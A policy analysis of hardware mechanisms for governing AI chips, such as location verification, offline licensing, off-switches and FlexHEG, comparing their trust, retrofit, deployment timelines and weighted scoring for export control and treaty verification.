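| Firmware signer | Sign a version without the check | Sign a version that rejects valid licences | Yes, if outsiders can read the code before owners install it |
| Licence issuer | License a smuggled chip | Refuse or delay an honest owner's licence | Owners notice refusals; others notice improper licences only if the issuer publishes them |
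| Inspector | Overlook altered chips | Pass on secrets from the data centre | Partly, by sending a second inspector from another organisation |

Someone who stole the issuer's signing key could sign licences for smuggled chips but couldn't use it to stop other people's chips, because a chip stops when it has no licence. If the issuer lost its only copy of the key, or an attack kept its office offline, honest owners' chips would stop as their licences ran out. Splitting the key among several officials makes theft harder, but then one official's absence may delay every licence.

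Better engineering would reduce most of the risks in the table, but not the risk of a deliberate refusal to issue licences. If the US government withheld a foreign owner's licences, the owner would know what had happened but might have nobody to appeal to.

### Open designs and several governments

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how rival governments might all come to rely on FlexHEG. Experts from each side would review an open design and ask for a justification of every choice. This would make a hidden weakness harder to insert, but not impossible. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating random numbers. They expect physical defences to be harder to check than software or chip logic, because engineers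 have fewer formal methods for proving that an enclosure is secure.

Governments would also need evidence that the factory had followed the design. Aarne and Petrie propose observers from each bloc, randomly chosen test sites and a detailed examination of about one finished device in a thousand. If somebody had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.999^1,000). With 100 altered devices, the chance would be below 10%. Assigning devices to customers at random would keep an attacker from buying the altered batch, but a single altered device might be enough to steal a model.

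If two blocs couldn't agree on one guarantee processor, each could supply its own, and the device would lock unless their outputs matched. This would prevent either bloc from forging an approval alone, but either could still lock the device by making its own processor give a different output. The arrangement therefore protects better against defeat than against abuse.

All the approving governments would have to sign any new rules. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, and a majority could extend it if the governments couldn't agree on a replacement. If the agreement included operating licences, a licence from any one government might be enough. If k of n governments must sign, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block a decision. With five governments, one refusal would block new rules and three would block an extension. If one government's licence were enough, all five would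 have to refuse to block it.

| Decision | Signatures needed | Refusals needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt new rules | 5 | 1 |
| Extend the current rules | 3 | 3 |
| License a chip | 1 | 5 |

The licensing rule makes it hard to disable a chip for political reasons, since all five governments would have to refuse to license it. But any one of them could also license a smuggled chip, so the rule would be useless for US export controls if China were among the five. If chips stopped when their rules expired, three governments could halt everybody's chips by refusing to extend the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest a backstop that would always let chips run in small clusters, or on workloads that particular authorities had already approved.

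A version of FlexHEG that only verifies claims requires less trust. It can't stop a chip, and the owner always knows what they are proving and can refuse. Other governments would probably take a refusal as a sign of cheating, but they would have to respond by ordinary political means.

### China's questions and Nvidia's denial

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules, as Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) explains. In a statement quoted by TRT World, the CAC referred to US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature tracking and remote shutdown technologies. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulators demanded an explanation and supporting documents. A summons isn't usually a penalty under Chinese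 law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. An Nvidia spokesperson replied the same day that the chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

The CAC's claim about tracking had some basis. The security features on Nvidia's recent chips make a timing check possible, and Nvidia later built one. TRT World reported that the company was exploring support for Hopper, the H20's generation. However, the customer has to install the software, so it isn't a hidden tracker.

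There is much less public evidence for the claim about remote shutdown. CNAS found that chips already have much of the functionality needed for on-chip governance, but that finding was about components, not a working shutdown system.

Outsiders can't easily confirm Nvidia's denial either, because its chip designs are confidential. The suspicion is also understandable because Nvidia signs the firmware, and an update might add offline licensing to existing chips. An owner could decline the update, but every buyer has to trust how Nvidia uses its signing key, with or without a location check.

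In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argued that hardwired kill switches would create a single point of failure beyond the user's control. It defended monitoring software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent: "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." The Action Fund quotes this sentence in support of the Chip Security Act but leaves out "optional".

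The missing word weakens the Action Fund's case, because a check that the law requires isn't optional. Nvidia also introduced Fleet Intelligence as an optional service, but now plans to make it compulsory for some overseas cloud providers. TechRadar reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that Nvidia hasn't disclosed the penalties for refusing. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell a provider more chips, so it wouldn't need a kill switch to apply pressure.

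### The Clipper comparison

Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy compare built-in controls to the Clipper chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993. Clipper encrypted voice and data but attached a "Law Enforcement Access Field" that let the government recover the key. The Center notes that only one commercial phone included the chip.

In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the access field and keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The Center also cites this flaw, but wrongly says it allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. Blaze's attack is more like a smuggler faking a chip's location than a hacker breaking in. The episode is good evidence that officials can overestimate a secret design, but it supports the Center's warning about new vulnerabilities less than the Center suggests.

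The Action Fund replies that location checks differ from Clipper in three ways: they need only a software update, they can't read the user's data, and companies would run them openly. The point about data is the strongest, because Clipper was meant for reading messages and a timing check doesn't need to read anything the chip computes. The lack of new hardware matters less, since software can leak information too. Company control may reassure American users, but a foreign government may see little difference, because the company would have to report suspected diversions to Washington.

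The two sides also disagree about whether the bill could lead to kill switches. The Action Fund says the bill forbids them, but the clause it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring one. CSIS describes a draft that went further and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The Center points to a section of the Senate bill that requires two departments to study ways of modifying the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. These accounts may refer to different versions of the text.

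The Center's concern about what might follow is reasonable, even though requiring a study of something doesn't require anyone to install it. By November 2026 the Senate had included the Act in its annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). That month Bill Foster, one of the Act's co-sponsors, said he would propose a stricter law in 2027 requiring each advanced chip to verify an operating licence, Infobae reports.

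### Which objections apply to which function

| Objection | Reporting a location | Remote disabling |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could read the user's data, as with Clipper | Only if the software collects more than it needs | Only if the mechanism also inspects the work |
| A breach could reveal where sensitive chips are | Yes | Only if licence requests reveal it |
| Attackers could stop the chips | Not through the check itself | Yes |
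| A central failure could halt honest users | No, the chips would keep running | Yes, once licences ran out |
| The user can't refuse | Yes, if the law or seller requires it | Yes, if the law or seller requires it |
| Buyers might go elsewhere | Yes | Yes, and probably more of them |

The Center's most serious warning, that an attack on the mechanism could endanger lives in hospitals or critical infrastructure, therefore applies mainly to mechanisms that can disable chips. It could apply indirectly to a location check. CSIS reports critics' concern that any feature that "calls home" gives attackers another way in, and a flaw in the monitoring software might let them take over the server it runs on. The Action Fund answers that the check would use existing features and add no new hardware vulnerabilities, but this doesn't address flaws in the monitoring software. Nvidia has released the Fleet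 Intelligence agent under an open-source licence, which helps because outsiders can examine the agent's code, though not the servers that receive its data.

### Sales lost to distrust

Buyers may act on a suspicion even if it is false. If distrust of a mechanism loses a chipmaker one sale in a thousand, and each chip sells for $30,000, the lost revenue averages $30 per chip, three times the estimated cost of the location check.

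CSIS argues that buyers may turn to suppliers in Europe or Israel that seem more neutral. It draws a parallel with Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets partly because of US control through embedded software. The parallel is only suggestive, because those governments also cited rising costs and strategic autonomy, and because few non-American companies sell leading AI chips.

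Nvidia's sales in China don't show whether fear of backdoors deters buyers. In August 2026 the company said its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. US restrictions or Chinese support for domestic chipmakers could alone explain that. Once Nvidia's new requirement takes effect, a better test would be to compare orders from the cloud providers that must use Fleet Intelligence with orders from similar providers that don't have to.

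The Action Fund expects location checks to increase exports, because the US government could allow more sales to regions with a smuggling risk if it knew where the chips were. That depends on the government relaxing its rules. According to The Standard, the Commerce Department said on 17 November 2026 that it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. If the department later exempts buyers there who accept a location check, the Action Fund's argument will look much stronger.

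### Whose trust the score describes

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes the prover, who tries to show compliance, from the verifier, who checks it. Under some treaties, every state would be both, so each would accept some exposure in return for information about the others. Under US export controls, by contrast, the American side is the verifier, the foreign buyer is the prover, and the buyer's government gets nothing in return for the exposure.

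The US government could reasonably rate single-government licensing highly on trust, because no other state has to sign anything, though it would still depend on Nvidia and the foundry. An importing government would rate the same scheme badly, since the US could stop its data centres during a trade dispute. FlexHEG with five approving governments would suit the importer better if it were one of the five, because it could veto new rules and license its own chips, but the US would lose sole control. A country outside the five would have to hope that they never all turned against it, although Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a seat.

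Suppose that, on a scale of 1 to 5, the US rates licensing 5 and FlexHEG 2 for trust, while the importer rates them 1 and 4. A scorecard that averaged these ratings would give both designs a 3, hiding the fact that the two governments rank them in opposite orders. Scorecards should therefore have a separate trust entry for each party, stating whether that party mainly worries that someone will defeat the mechanism or that someone will abuse it.

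## Judging retrofit and time to deployment

Software mechanisms can reach many of the chips already in use, but the chips' owners can usually refuse them. Mechanisms built into a chip's circuits are much harder to refuse, but they can only go into chips that haven't been made yet. A retrofit rating therefore needs to state what share of existing chips a mechanism could reach and whether owners can refuse it.

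### What has to change

| What must change | Example | Can it reach chips already sold? | Can the owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service on outside servers | Landmark servers | Only chips that already run software to answer them | Yes, by keeping the chip offline |
| A software agent | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Yes, on supported models | Yes, by not installing it or by removing it |
| Signed firmware | Offline licensing | Yes, on models with the right security features | Yes for an update; no if the chip arrives with it |
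| The board or enclosure | Guarantee processor in a network card | Yes, but a technician must visit | Yes, by turning the technician away |
| The chip itself | Embedded off-switch | No | Only by keeping older chips or buying from another maker |

A service on outside servers is the easiest to change because its operator needs nobody else's permission. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, and of other chips in its data centres, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. But Google controls both the chips and the servers. A chipmaker's customers own the hardware, so a location check also needs a program on the customer's machine.

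Such a program, or agent, is as easy to remove as any other software. This matters little if the owner wants to prove something. For example, Petrie and Aarne mention that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing software that credibly records how a developer trained a model, which an honest developer would have a reason to run. A smuggler would have no reason to run an agent unless the seller made it a condition of supply, as Nvidia has started to do for some customers.

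A scorecard needs separate entries for firmware on chips already in service and firmware on new chips. The owner of a chip already in service can decline an update that adds a licence check. If the check is installed at the factory, secure boot and rollback protection are supposed to stop the owner from removing it. The manufacturer could pressure existing owners by bundling the check with security fixes, though some would probably go without the fixes. Petrie and Aarne note that several companies make components for each AI accelerator, so the main chip designer wouldn't necessarily have to cooperate. Without the designer's cooperation, the update would run on a network or management component, which may have access to less information about the chip's work.

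Retrofitted hardware is slower to install, but it can reach chips whose owners will never buy the next generation. Petrie and Aarne think retrofitting may be especially important for countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest products. One option is to plug a guarantee processor into a spare slot. A tray in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips, has eight storage-drive slots, and some may be empty. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read an AI chip's memory directly, but its confidential computing mode currently blocks that access. An owner who wanted both the guarantee processor and confidential computing would have to wait for Nvidia to make them compatible.

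The labour might be manageable. If a technician could retrofit ten servers a day, each with eight chips, fifty technicians could reach a million chips in a year of 250 working days. Developing the device and getting into the buildings would probably take longer. A country under export controls would be unlikely to admit the technicians unless an agreement gave it something in return.

Changes to the chip itself depend on the chipmaker's design schedule. Nvidia doesn't publish its schedule, but according to sources cited by Petrie and Aarne, a major architectural change takes about three years from design to rollout.

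### Four different times

Scorecards often give one figure for time to deployment, but it could refer to any of four events: a prototype of the mechanism works, customers can get it as a product, a law requires it, or most chips have it. Delay-based location verification had reached the first two by November 2026.

A prototype only has to work on one type of chip in a demonstration to a sympathetic audience, while a product has to work on customers' varied equipment and needs ongoing maintenance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that working prototypes of location verification exist on H100s. Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own version but not released it when Reuters (2025) reported on it on 10 December 2025. The company has since made Fleet Intelligence generally available.

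The legal requirement has taken longer. AI Frontiers reports that Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025 and that a bipartisan group of representatives introduced a House version six days later. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that lawmakers were still weighing it more than 18 months later. Writing regulations after a law passes would add to the delay. Before Representative Bill Foster introduced his bill, Reuters reported that it would give the Department of Commerce six months to write them. If Congress passed the Act in January 2027 and the department took six months, the requirement would start 26 months after the Senate bill was introduced.

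Wide coverage means little unless the assessor specifies which chips need to be covered and what share of them is enough, because a mechanism could be on 90% of all AI chips but on none of those that smugglers handle.

These events can also overlap or come in a different order. Location verification became a product before any law required it, partly because data-centre operators want to know where their equipment is, so adding up all four times would overstate its delay. Few customers would pay for an off-switch that somebody else controls, so a chipmaker would probably wait for a legal requirement before turning one into a product. The engineering time alone would therefore understate the off-switch's delay.

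### Checking the CNAS estimate

Ansari relays a January 2024 CNAS estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, or five and a half to eight years in total.

Petrie and Aarne's range of 3.7 to 7.9 years for hardware built into the chip or its board has almost the same upper end. They allow one to four years to get the change into all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace the old ones. Their minimum is shorter partly because they are more optimistic about design, and partly because they count only frontier AI development, where older chips stop being useful sooner than elsewhere.

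By the CNAS report's estimate, chip firms that started work when it was published would have finished development between July 2025 and January 2028. Nvidia privately demonstrated location verification within 23 months of publication, which fits that range. This only weakly supports the estimate, because Nvidia built the feature in software on security functions its chips already had. An off-switch or a guarantee processor wouldn't have that large head start.

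There is almost nothing to check for those designs. In April 2026, 27 months after the CNAS report, Ansari rated on-chip metering, embedded off-switches and FlexHEG as still lacking working prototypes. The estimate counts from the day a leading chipmaker starts work, so the lack of prototypes doesn't show that it was too optimistic. Unless a leading chipmaker has started without announcing it, the 18 months haven't begun. A government also has to wait for a company to agree to start, so an entry such as "18 months to four years after a chipmaker commits" would be more accurate than a calendar date.

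### How many chips get left behind

While a mechanism is in development, companies keep installing chips without it. Suppose total installed computing power doubles every d months (for example, 10), every new chip has the mechanism from a certain date, and nobody retires old chips. The share of computing power without the mechanism t months after that date is then 2^(−t/d).

If the installed computing power on the starting date is 100 units, the total is about 528 units after 24 months and about 2,786 after 48. The original 100 units fall to 19% of the total and then to 3.6%, but the amount of computing power outside the scheme does not change.

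Delay has the opposite effect. If installed power is 100 units today and the mechanism starts in 18 months, about 348 units will lack it. If it starts in 48 months, about 2,786 units will. These are the two ends of the CNAS development range, and the later start leaves eight times as much installed power without the mechanism.

The 10-month doubling time is slightly too long for current conditions. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page from a research institute that tracks AI trends, reported on 29 October 2026 that new computing capacity was doubling every nine months. That figure measures the computing power of chips sold each quarter, whereas the calculation needs the growth rate of all installed computing power. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the two growth rates converge. Epoch AI also reported in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which gives a doubling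 time of just under nine months.

| Doubling time | Basis | Share without the mechanism after 24 months | After 48 months | Uncovered stock if the start is at month 48, compared with month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Growth of total capacity from 2022, as estimated in January 2026 | 9% | 0.9% | About 20 times as large |
| 9 months | Latest estimate | 16% | 2.5% | 10 times |
| 10 months | The example above | 19% | 3.6% | 8 times |
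| 18 months | Assumed slowdown | 40% | 16% | About 3 times |

The seven-month row is based on Epoch AI's earlier estimate that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth was unusually fast in 2023, when quarterly additions rose roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but says it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. With faster growth, more capacity ships without the mechanism during each month of delay, but the old chips' share of total capacity also falls faster once the mechanism starts.

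If every chipmaker adopted the mechanism on the same day, 90% of installed computing power would have it after 30 months at the nine-month rate, and 97.5% after four years. In that case, the four years CNAS allows for the mechanism to spread may be generous. Epoch AI put Nvidia's share of total computing power at over 60%. If only Nvidia adopted the mechanism, and supplied 60% of new computing power, about 41% of the total would still lack it after four years, and the amount without it would keep growing.

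Whether the percentage or the amount matters depends on the purpose. If the aim is to supervise the largest training runs, an old stock that has shrunk to 2.5% of the world's computing power may be tolerable, since most frontier developers will have moved to newer chips. The amount matters more for export enforcement. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that cumulative capacity had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s. O'Gara and colleagues gave more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses for training. A stock of 15 million would be enough for 150 clusters of 100,000, even after newer chips had made it a small fraction of the total.

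Some of those chips will wear out. If every chip lasted three years, roughly the working life O'Gara and colleagues give, the old stock would be gone after 36 months. But buyers who can't legally get newer chips have a good reason to keep old ones running longer, so the old stock would probably last longest among the buyers export officials most want to restrict.

The same calculation gives the value of retrofit. An update that reaches half the installed base on the starting date halves the uncovered stock, which is equivalent to starting one doubling time earlier, or nine months at the current rate. Reaching three-quarters is equivalent to starting 18 months earlier. However, the chips that an update misses are unlikely to be a random selection, because owners with something to hide would be the most eager to refuse it.

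A chipmaker could also gain time by building the circuits into its chips now and leaving them switched off until a law requires them. Coverage would then start growing before politicians had agreed on any rules. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that research can't wait for a crisis, because changes take so long to reach production, and that it should give governments tools they can later choose whether to use. A dormant off-switch would badly damage trust, however, because it closely resembles the hidden shutdown function that Chinese regulators accused Nvidia of building.

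### What Fleet Intelligence has reached

Fleet Intelligence is the best available test of how fast an optional mechanism spreads. The customer installs an agent with ordinary Linux tools, and the agent sends readings from the server to a free service that Nvidia runs. According to Nvidia, the agent is read-only and does not change the server's configuration.

The service also checks the chip's integrity once a day or when the customer asks. The agent collects measurements of the chip's configuration, signed with certificates on the device. Nvidia's attestation service compares them with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass indicates that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but it does not show where the chip is.

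In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia expected to introduce the feature on Blackwell and was exploring support for two older generations, Hopper and Ampere. The released service supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but not Ampere. Its attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the service can receive readings from a Hopper chip but can't verify the chip's identity. This limit probably comes from the service rather than the hardware, because the H100, a Hopper chip, has its own attestation feature.

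This greatly affects the retrofit rating. Epoch AI's sales estimates add up to about 2.7 million H100 and H200 chips in 2024 alone, all of them Hopper. A rating of "works on chips already sold" would be correct for monitoring those chips but wrong for attesting them.

CBS News reports that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips by November 2026. The figure comes from Nvidia, and Voltgrid News notes that no outside party has checked it and that Nvidia gave no total from which to calculate a share. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 680,000 H100 and H200 chips in the last quarter of 2024. About a year after Nvidia introduced the tool, it covered roughly as many chips as Nvidia had sold of these two models every two weeks in that quarter. The number of chips outside the service almost certainly grew by far more than 100,000 over the same year.

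Nvidia also doesn't necessarily know where each covered chip is. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. While the tool was optional, the customers who enrolled were those who wanted to monitor their own equipment, and their chips were probably among the least likely to end up in China.

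A year of voluntary use is a poor guide to what a requirement would achieve. Nvidia already had working software, and a requirement could spread it quickly among the companies that buy directly from Nvidia. It would be much less effective for chips that had already passed through several resellers, because Nvidia may not know who owns them now.

### The dispute over readiness

Trade associations have argued since 2025 that location verification isn't ready to be required by law. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others asked a House committee for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation, Transformer reports. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association still called the Chip Security Act's requirements untested and potentially unworkable.

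According to Infobae, Foster says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately said it could comply. His account is unconfirmed, and as a co-sponsor of the bill he has an interest in it looking practical.

Even if he remembers the conversation correctly, it may be weak evidence about timing checks, because the Act does not prescribe a method. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank that supports the bill, says a company could choose software, firmware, hardware or potentially on-site inspections. Infobae lists sworn company statements as another option. Nvidia may have meant that it could comply by sending inspectors. The same flexibility weakens the association's claim that the requirements might be unworkable, since companies already know how to inspect a data centre.

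The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". This claim concerns the stage before a prototype, so it is compatible with the association's view that the technology was untested. The Action Fund and the trade associations disagree more sharply about whether large-scale deployment or the law should come first. According to the Action Fund, the associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because hardly anyone would deploy it on that scale without a law.

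The objection is partly right, but Fleet Intelligence weakens it. A voluntary product on 100,000 chips can provide evidence about installation problems, failed checks and the work of following them up. Nvidia could publish figures on all three without waiting for Congress. If it did, it would be hard to call the technology untested for routine use by honest customers.

They would not settle whether the system can withstand a dishonest owner. The agent runs on a server that the owner controls, but a customer who installed it to find overheating chips has no reason to attack it. Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted country. To test that, an outside team would need its own enrolled chips and the freedom to alter the server, delay the replies or ship the hardware abroad. The test would also need a published count of how often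 Nvidia's service detected these attempts.

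## Combining the ratings: a worked comparison

The usual way to turn separate ratings into a ranking is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. For example, two mechanisms might be scored from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) on tamper resistance and time to deployment. One runs in firmware and scores 2 for tamper resistance and 4 for time. The other is built into the chip and scores 4 and 1. At equal weights, the firmware mechanism wins by 3.0 to 2.5. If tamper resistance has 70% of the weight, it loses by 2.6 to 3.1. The order changes when the weight on tamper resistance passes 60%, so two officials who agree on every score can still choose different mechanisms.

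Adding scores also assumes that every step up the scale is worth the same. Suppose a third mechanism gets 3 for both criteria. At equal weights, it scores 3.0 and the built-in mechanism scores 2.5. If the four levels are numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead, it scores 4.0 and the built-in mechanism scores 4.5, so the order reverses even though both mechanisms are still rated at the same levels. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists this doubling scheme among several ways of numbering levels. Krisper objects that a scale which only puts things in order doesn't support addition, a point that goes back to S. S. Stevens's work on measurement.

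Much of the evidence against such scoring concerns risk matrices, which are tables that combine ratings of how often a hazard occurs and how much harm it does. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random if frequent hazards tend to be mild. Chip mechanisms have a similar pattern, since those hardest to tamper with tend to be the slowest to arrive. Cox's results don't carry over directly to a weighted sum, but the ratings being added can still put very different quantities at the same level.

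Krisper recommends replacing such scales with numerical ranges and probabilities. That would be better where the numbers exist, but they don't for some of the most important entries here, such as what a state would pay to defeat each additional enclosure. A scorecard can still help if its levels are defined as quantities where possible and someone tests whether the ranking holds up under reasonable changes.

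### Settling the decision first

Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, has argued that anyone comparing mechanisms must first settle what assurance they want and what alternatives already exist. Both can change the ranking. A mechanism that only has to give officials grounds for a visit can be much weaker than one that has to convince a rival government. If inspectors already provide the assurance, a new function on the chip is worth only what it adds to their work.

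Someone also has to decide whose preferences count. The UK Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) advises analysts to address this openly, because scores and weights reflect such a decision even when it is unstated.

In the first decision, the US government wants to detect the diversion of newly exported chips to China within a year, and the comparison uses US officials' preferences. The adversary is a smuggler who has the chips, can afford ordinary laboratory equipment and doesn't want to be caught. Avellar and Grunewald define verification as obtaining information to determine "with a high degree of confidence" whether somebody has violated export controls. Alerts followed by investigations could provide that information, so the mechanism doesn't have to stop any chips.

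In the second decision, two rival states have agreed to limit the computation used in any one training run. They want to verify the limit eight years after chipmakers start work on any new hardware that verification needs. The adversary is a state that owns the chips, controls the buildings that house them and may have made the chips itself, but will cheat only in secret. Each state will reject evidence that the other could have forged.

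The same name can cover designs with very different strengths, so each option needs an exact variant.

| Option | Detecting diversion | Verifying the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Current export licences and customer checks | Declarations and each state's own intelligence |
| Inspection alone | Visits to a sample of sites, with checks that the chips run | Short-notice visits by mixed teams, with seals and laboratory tests of sample chips |
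| Location check | Software agent required by the seller, timed by landmark servers | Key in tamper-resistant hardware, timed by servers that both states run |
| Offline licensing | Firmware licence that the US government renews monthly | Firmware licence signed by two of three parties: the two states and a neutral body |
| Embedded off-switch | Security blocks in new chips, with US licences | The same circuits, with the two-of-three rule |
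| FlexHEG | Built-in guarantee processor that also reports location | Built-in processor that verifies claims but can't stop the chip, in an enclosure that can be checked remotely |

The table includes doing nothing because that is what a government is left with if it rejects every other option. When a treaty has only two parties, requiring one signature would let each state license its own chips without limit, while requiring both would let each state halt the other's chips. The two-of-three rule adds a neutral third party so that neither state can do these things alone, though the neutral body and one state could still act together to halt the other state's chips.

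The treaty version of FlexHEG only verifies claims, because states are unlikely to accept more. According to Ansari, its designers concede that fully automatic compliance checking on the device is "unlikely to be feasible", partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty.

### Choosing criteria and defining levels

Retrofit and time to deployment measure different things, but a mechanism that needs no new chip scores better on both. In the first example, the firmware mechanism led by half a point at equal weights. If retrofit is added as a third column, with the same scores of 4 and 1 as for time, the lead grows to 1.33 points (3.33 against 2.0). Adding the column reduces the weight on tampering from a half to a third, although nobody chose to reduce it.

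*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the UK Treasury's Green Book on appraisal, recommends criteria that don't directly influence each other. It also warns against deleting one of two correlated criteria unless there is a clear causal link. For these decisions, a single column can replace both. The table below calls it coverage, meaning the approximate share of the relevant chips that the option will provide information about by the deadline. Doing nothing gets the lowest score because paperwork that covers every chip but doesn't show where the chip is now adds no information.

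Effectiveness is also included, in its narrow sense. These are the levels for detecting diversion, assuming a chip that costs $30,000.

| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | No evidence of where a chip is | Reveals some moves to China | Reveals most moves | Reveals nearly all, including in transit |
| Tampering: cost of defeat per chip | Under $100 | $100 to $3,000 | $3,000 to $30,000 | Over $30,000 |
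| Coverage within a year | Under 5% | 5 to 25% | 25 to 75% | Over 75% |
| Added cost per chip | Over $1,500 | $300 to $1,500 | $30 to $300 | Under $30 |
| Trust: could one party defeat or abuse it? | Yes, unseen | Yes, and others would notice too late | Yes, but others would notice in time | No, several would have to collude |
| Privacy: what outsiders learn | The work itself | Site details or training schedules | A region or a running total | Nothing new |
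| Speed lost | Over 10% | 3 to 10% | 1 to 3% | Under 1% |

The boundaries are partly arbitrary, which can affect the result. In a summary of *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, the petroleum engineers' society SPE reports that a small change in category ranges can greatly change how a matrix ranks risks. The paper also describes a matrix in which every loss above $20 million falls in the top category, so a $50 billion loss gets the same score as one 2,500 times smaller. The tampering levels have a milder version of this fault, because a location check that costs $150 to defeat gets the same score as one that costs $2,900 to defeat.

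### Minimum requirements

A weighted sum lets a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on another. This is reasonable for small differences, such as a slightly slower chip in return for a slightly lower price, but not when a weakness makes the whole mechanism useless. Using the weights given below, a location check that any smuggler could defeat for $50 a chip would still score 2.65, almost a point more than doing nothing. It would earn most of those points by being cheap, fast and widely installed.

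The Green Book method deals with this by rejecting any option that fails a minimum threshold before weighing the rest. For detecting diversion, an option must score at least 2 on each of effectiveness, tampering and coverage. For the treaty, trust replaces coverage, because a state could tolerate slow deployment for longer than it could tolerate a rival's ability to deceive it undetected. Doing nothing stays in the comparison as the baseline, whatever its score.

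A minimum requirement exaggerates small differences between options near the threshold. For example, an option expected to reach 4% of chips is rejected while one expected to reach 6% passes, though neither estimate is accurate to within two percentage points. It therefore helps to reject only options that fall short across their whole range of uncertainty. Those whose range includes the threshold can be kept provisionally.

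### Detecting diversion within a year

The next step is to set weights. Analysts should ask how much the difference between the worst and best performance on each criterion matters, not just how important the criterion is in general. This is called swing weighting. In the Green Book supplement's example, a family choosing a car cares a great deal about safety, but safety should have little weight in their choice if all the cars are about equally safe. The supplement treats simple scoring and weighting, without this step, as non-compliant with the Green Book.

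Because the levels are fixed, the weight of each criterion depends on how much US officials would gain by moving from level 1 to level 4 on that criterion. The weights below assume that they would value going from almost no coverage to nearly full coverage as much as going from no evidence to nearly complete evidence. Privacy and speed get little weight because foreign buyers bear most of those burdens. An importing government would probably object to these low weights.

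The scores are illustrative judgements based on the evidence discussed under each criterion. The figures in brackets are the range of scores a well-informed person might reasonably give.

| Criterion | Weight | Doing nothing | Inspection alone | Location check | Offline licensing | Off-switch | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 25% | 1 | 3 (2–3) | 3 (2–3) | 1 | 1 | 3 (2–3) |
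| Tampering | 20% | 1 | 3 (2–3) | 2 (1–3) | 2 (1–3) | 3 (1–4) | 3 (2–4) |
| Coverage | 25% | 1 | 2 (1–2) | 3 (2–3) | 2 (1–2) | 1 | 1 |
| Cost | 10% | 4 | 3 (2–4) | 4 (3–4) | 3 (2–4) | 3 (2–4) | 2 (1–3) |
| Trust | 10% | 2 (1–2) | 3 (2–3) | 2 (2–3) | 3 (2–3) | 3 (2–3) | 3 (2–3) |
| Privacy | 5% | 4 | 2 (2–3) | 3 (2–3) | 3 (3–4) | 4 | 3 (1–4) |
| Speed | 5% | 4 | 4 | 4 (3–4) | 3 (2–4) | 3 (2–4) | 2 (1–4) |
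| **Weighted score** | | **1.70** | **2.75** | **2.85** | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.35 |
| Score with levels 1, 2, 4, 8 | | 2.50 | 3.60 | 4.00 | 2.35 | 2.70 | 2.95 |
| Meets the minimum? | | Baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Offline licensing and the off-switch fail on effectiveness, because a front company could collect licences for chips it had already sent to China. The off-switch and FlexHEG fail on coverage, because no chip with either could be on sale within a year. Totals for all three are included only to show the effect of adding up ratings without minimum requirements, which would have ranked FlexHEG third even though it couldn't be ready in time.

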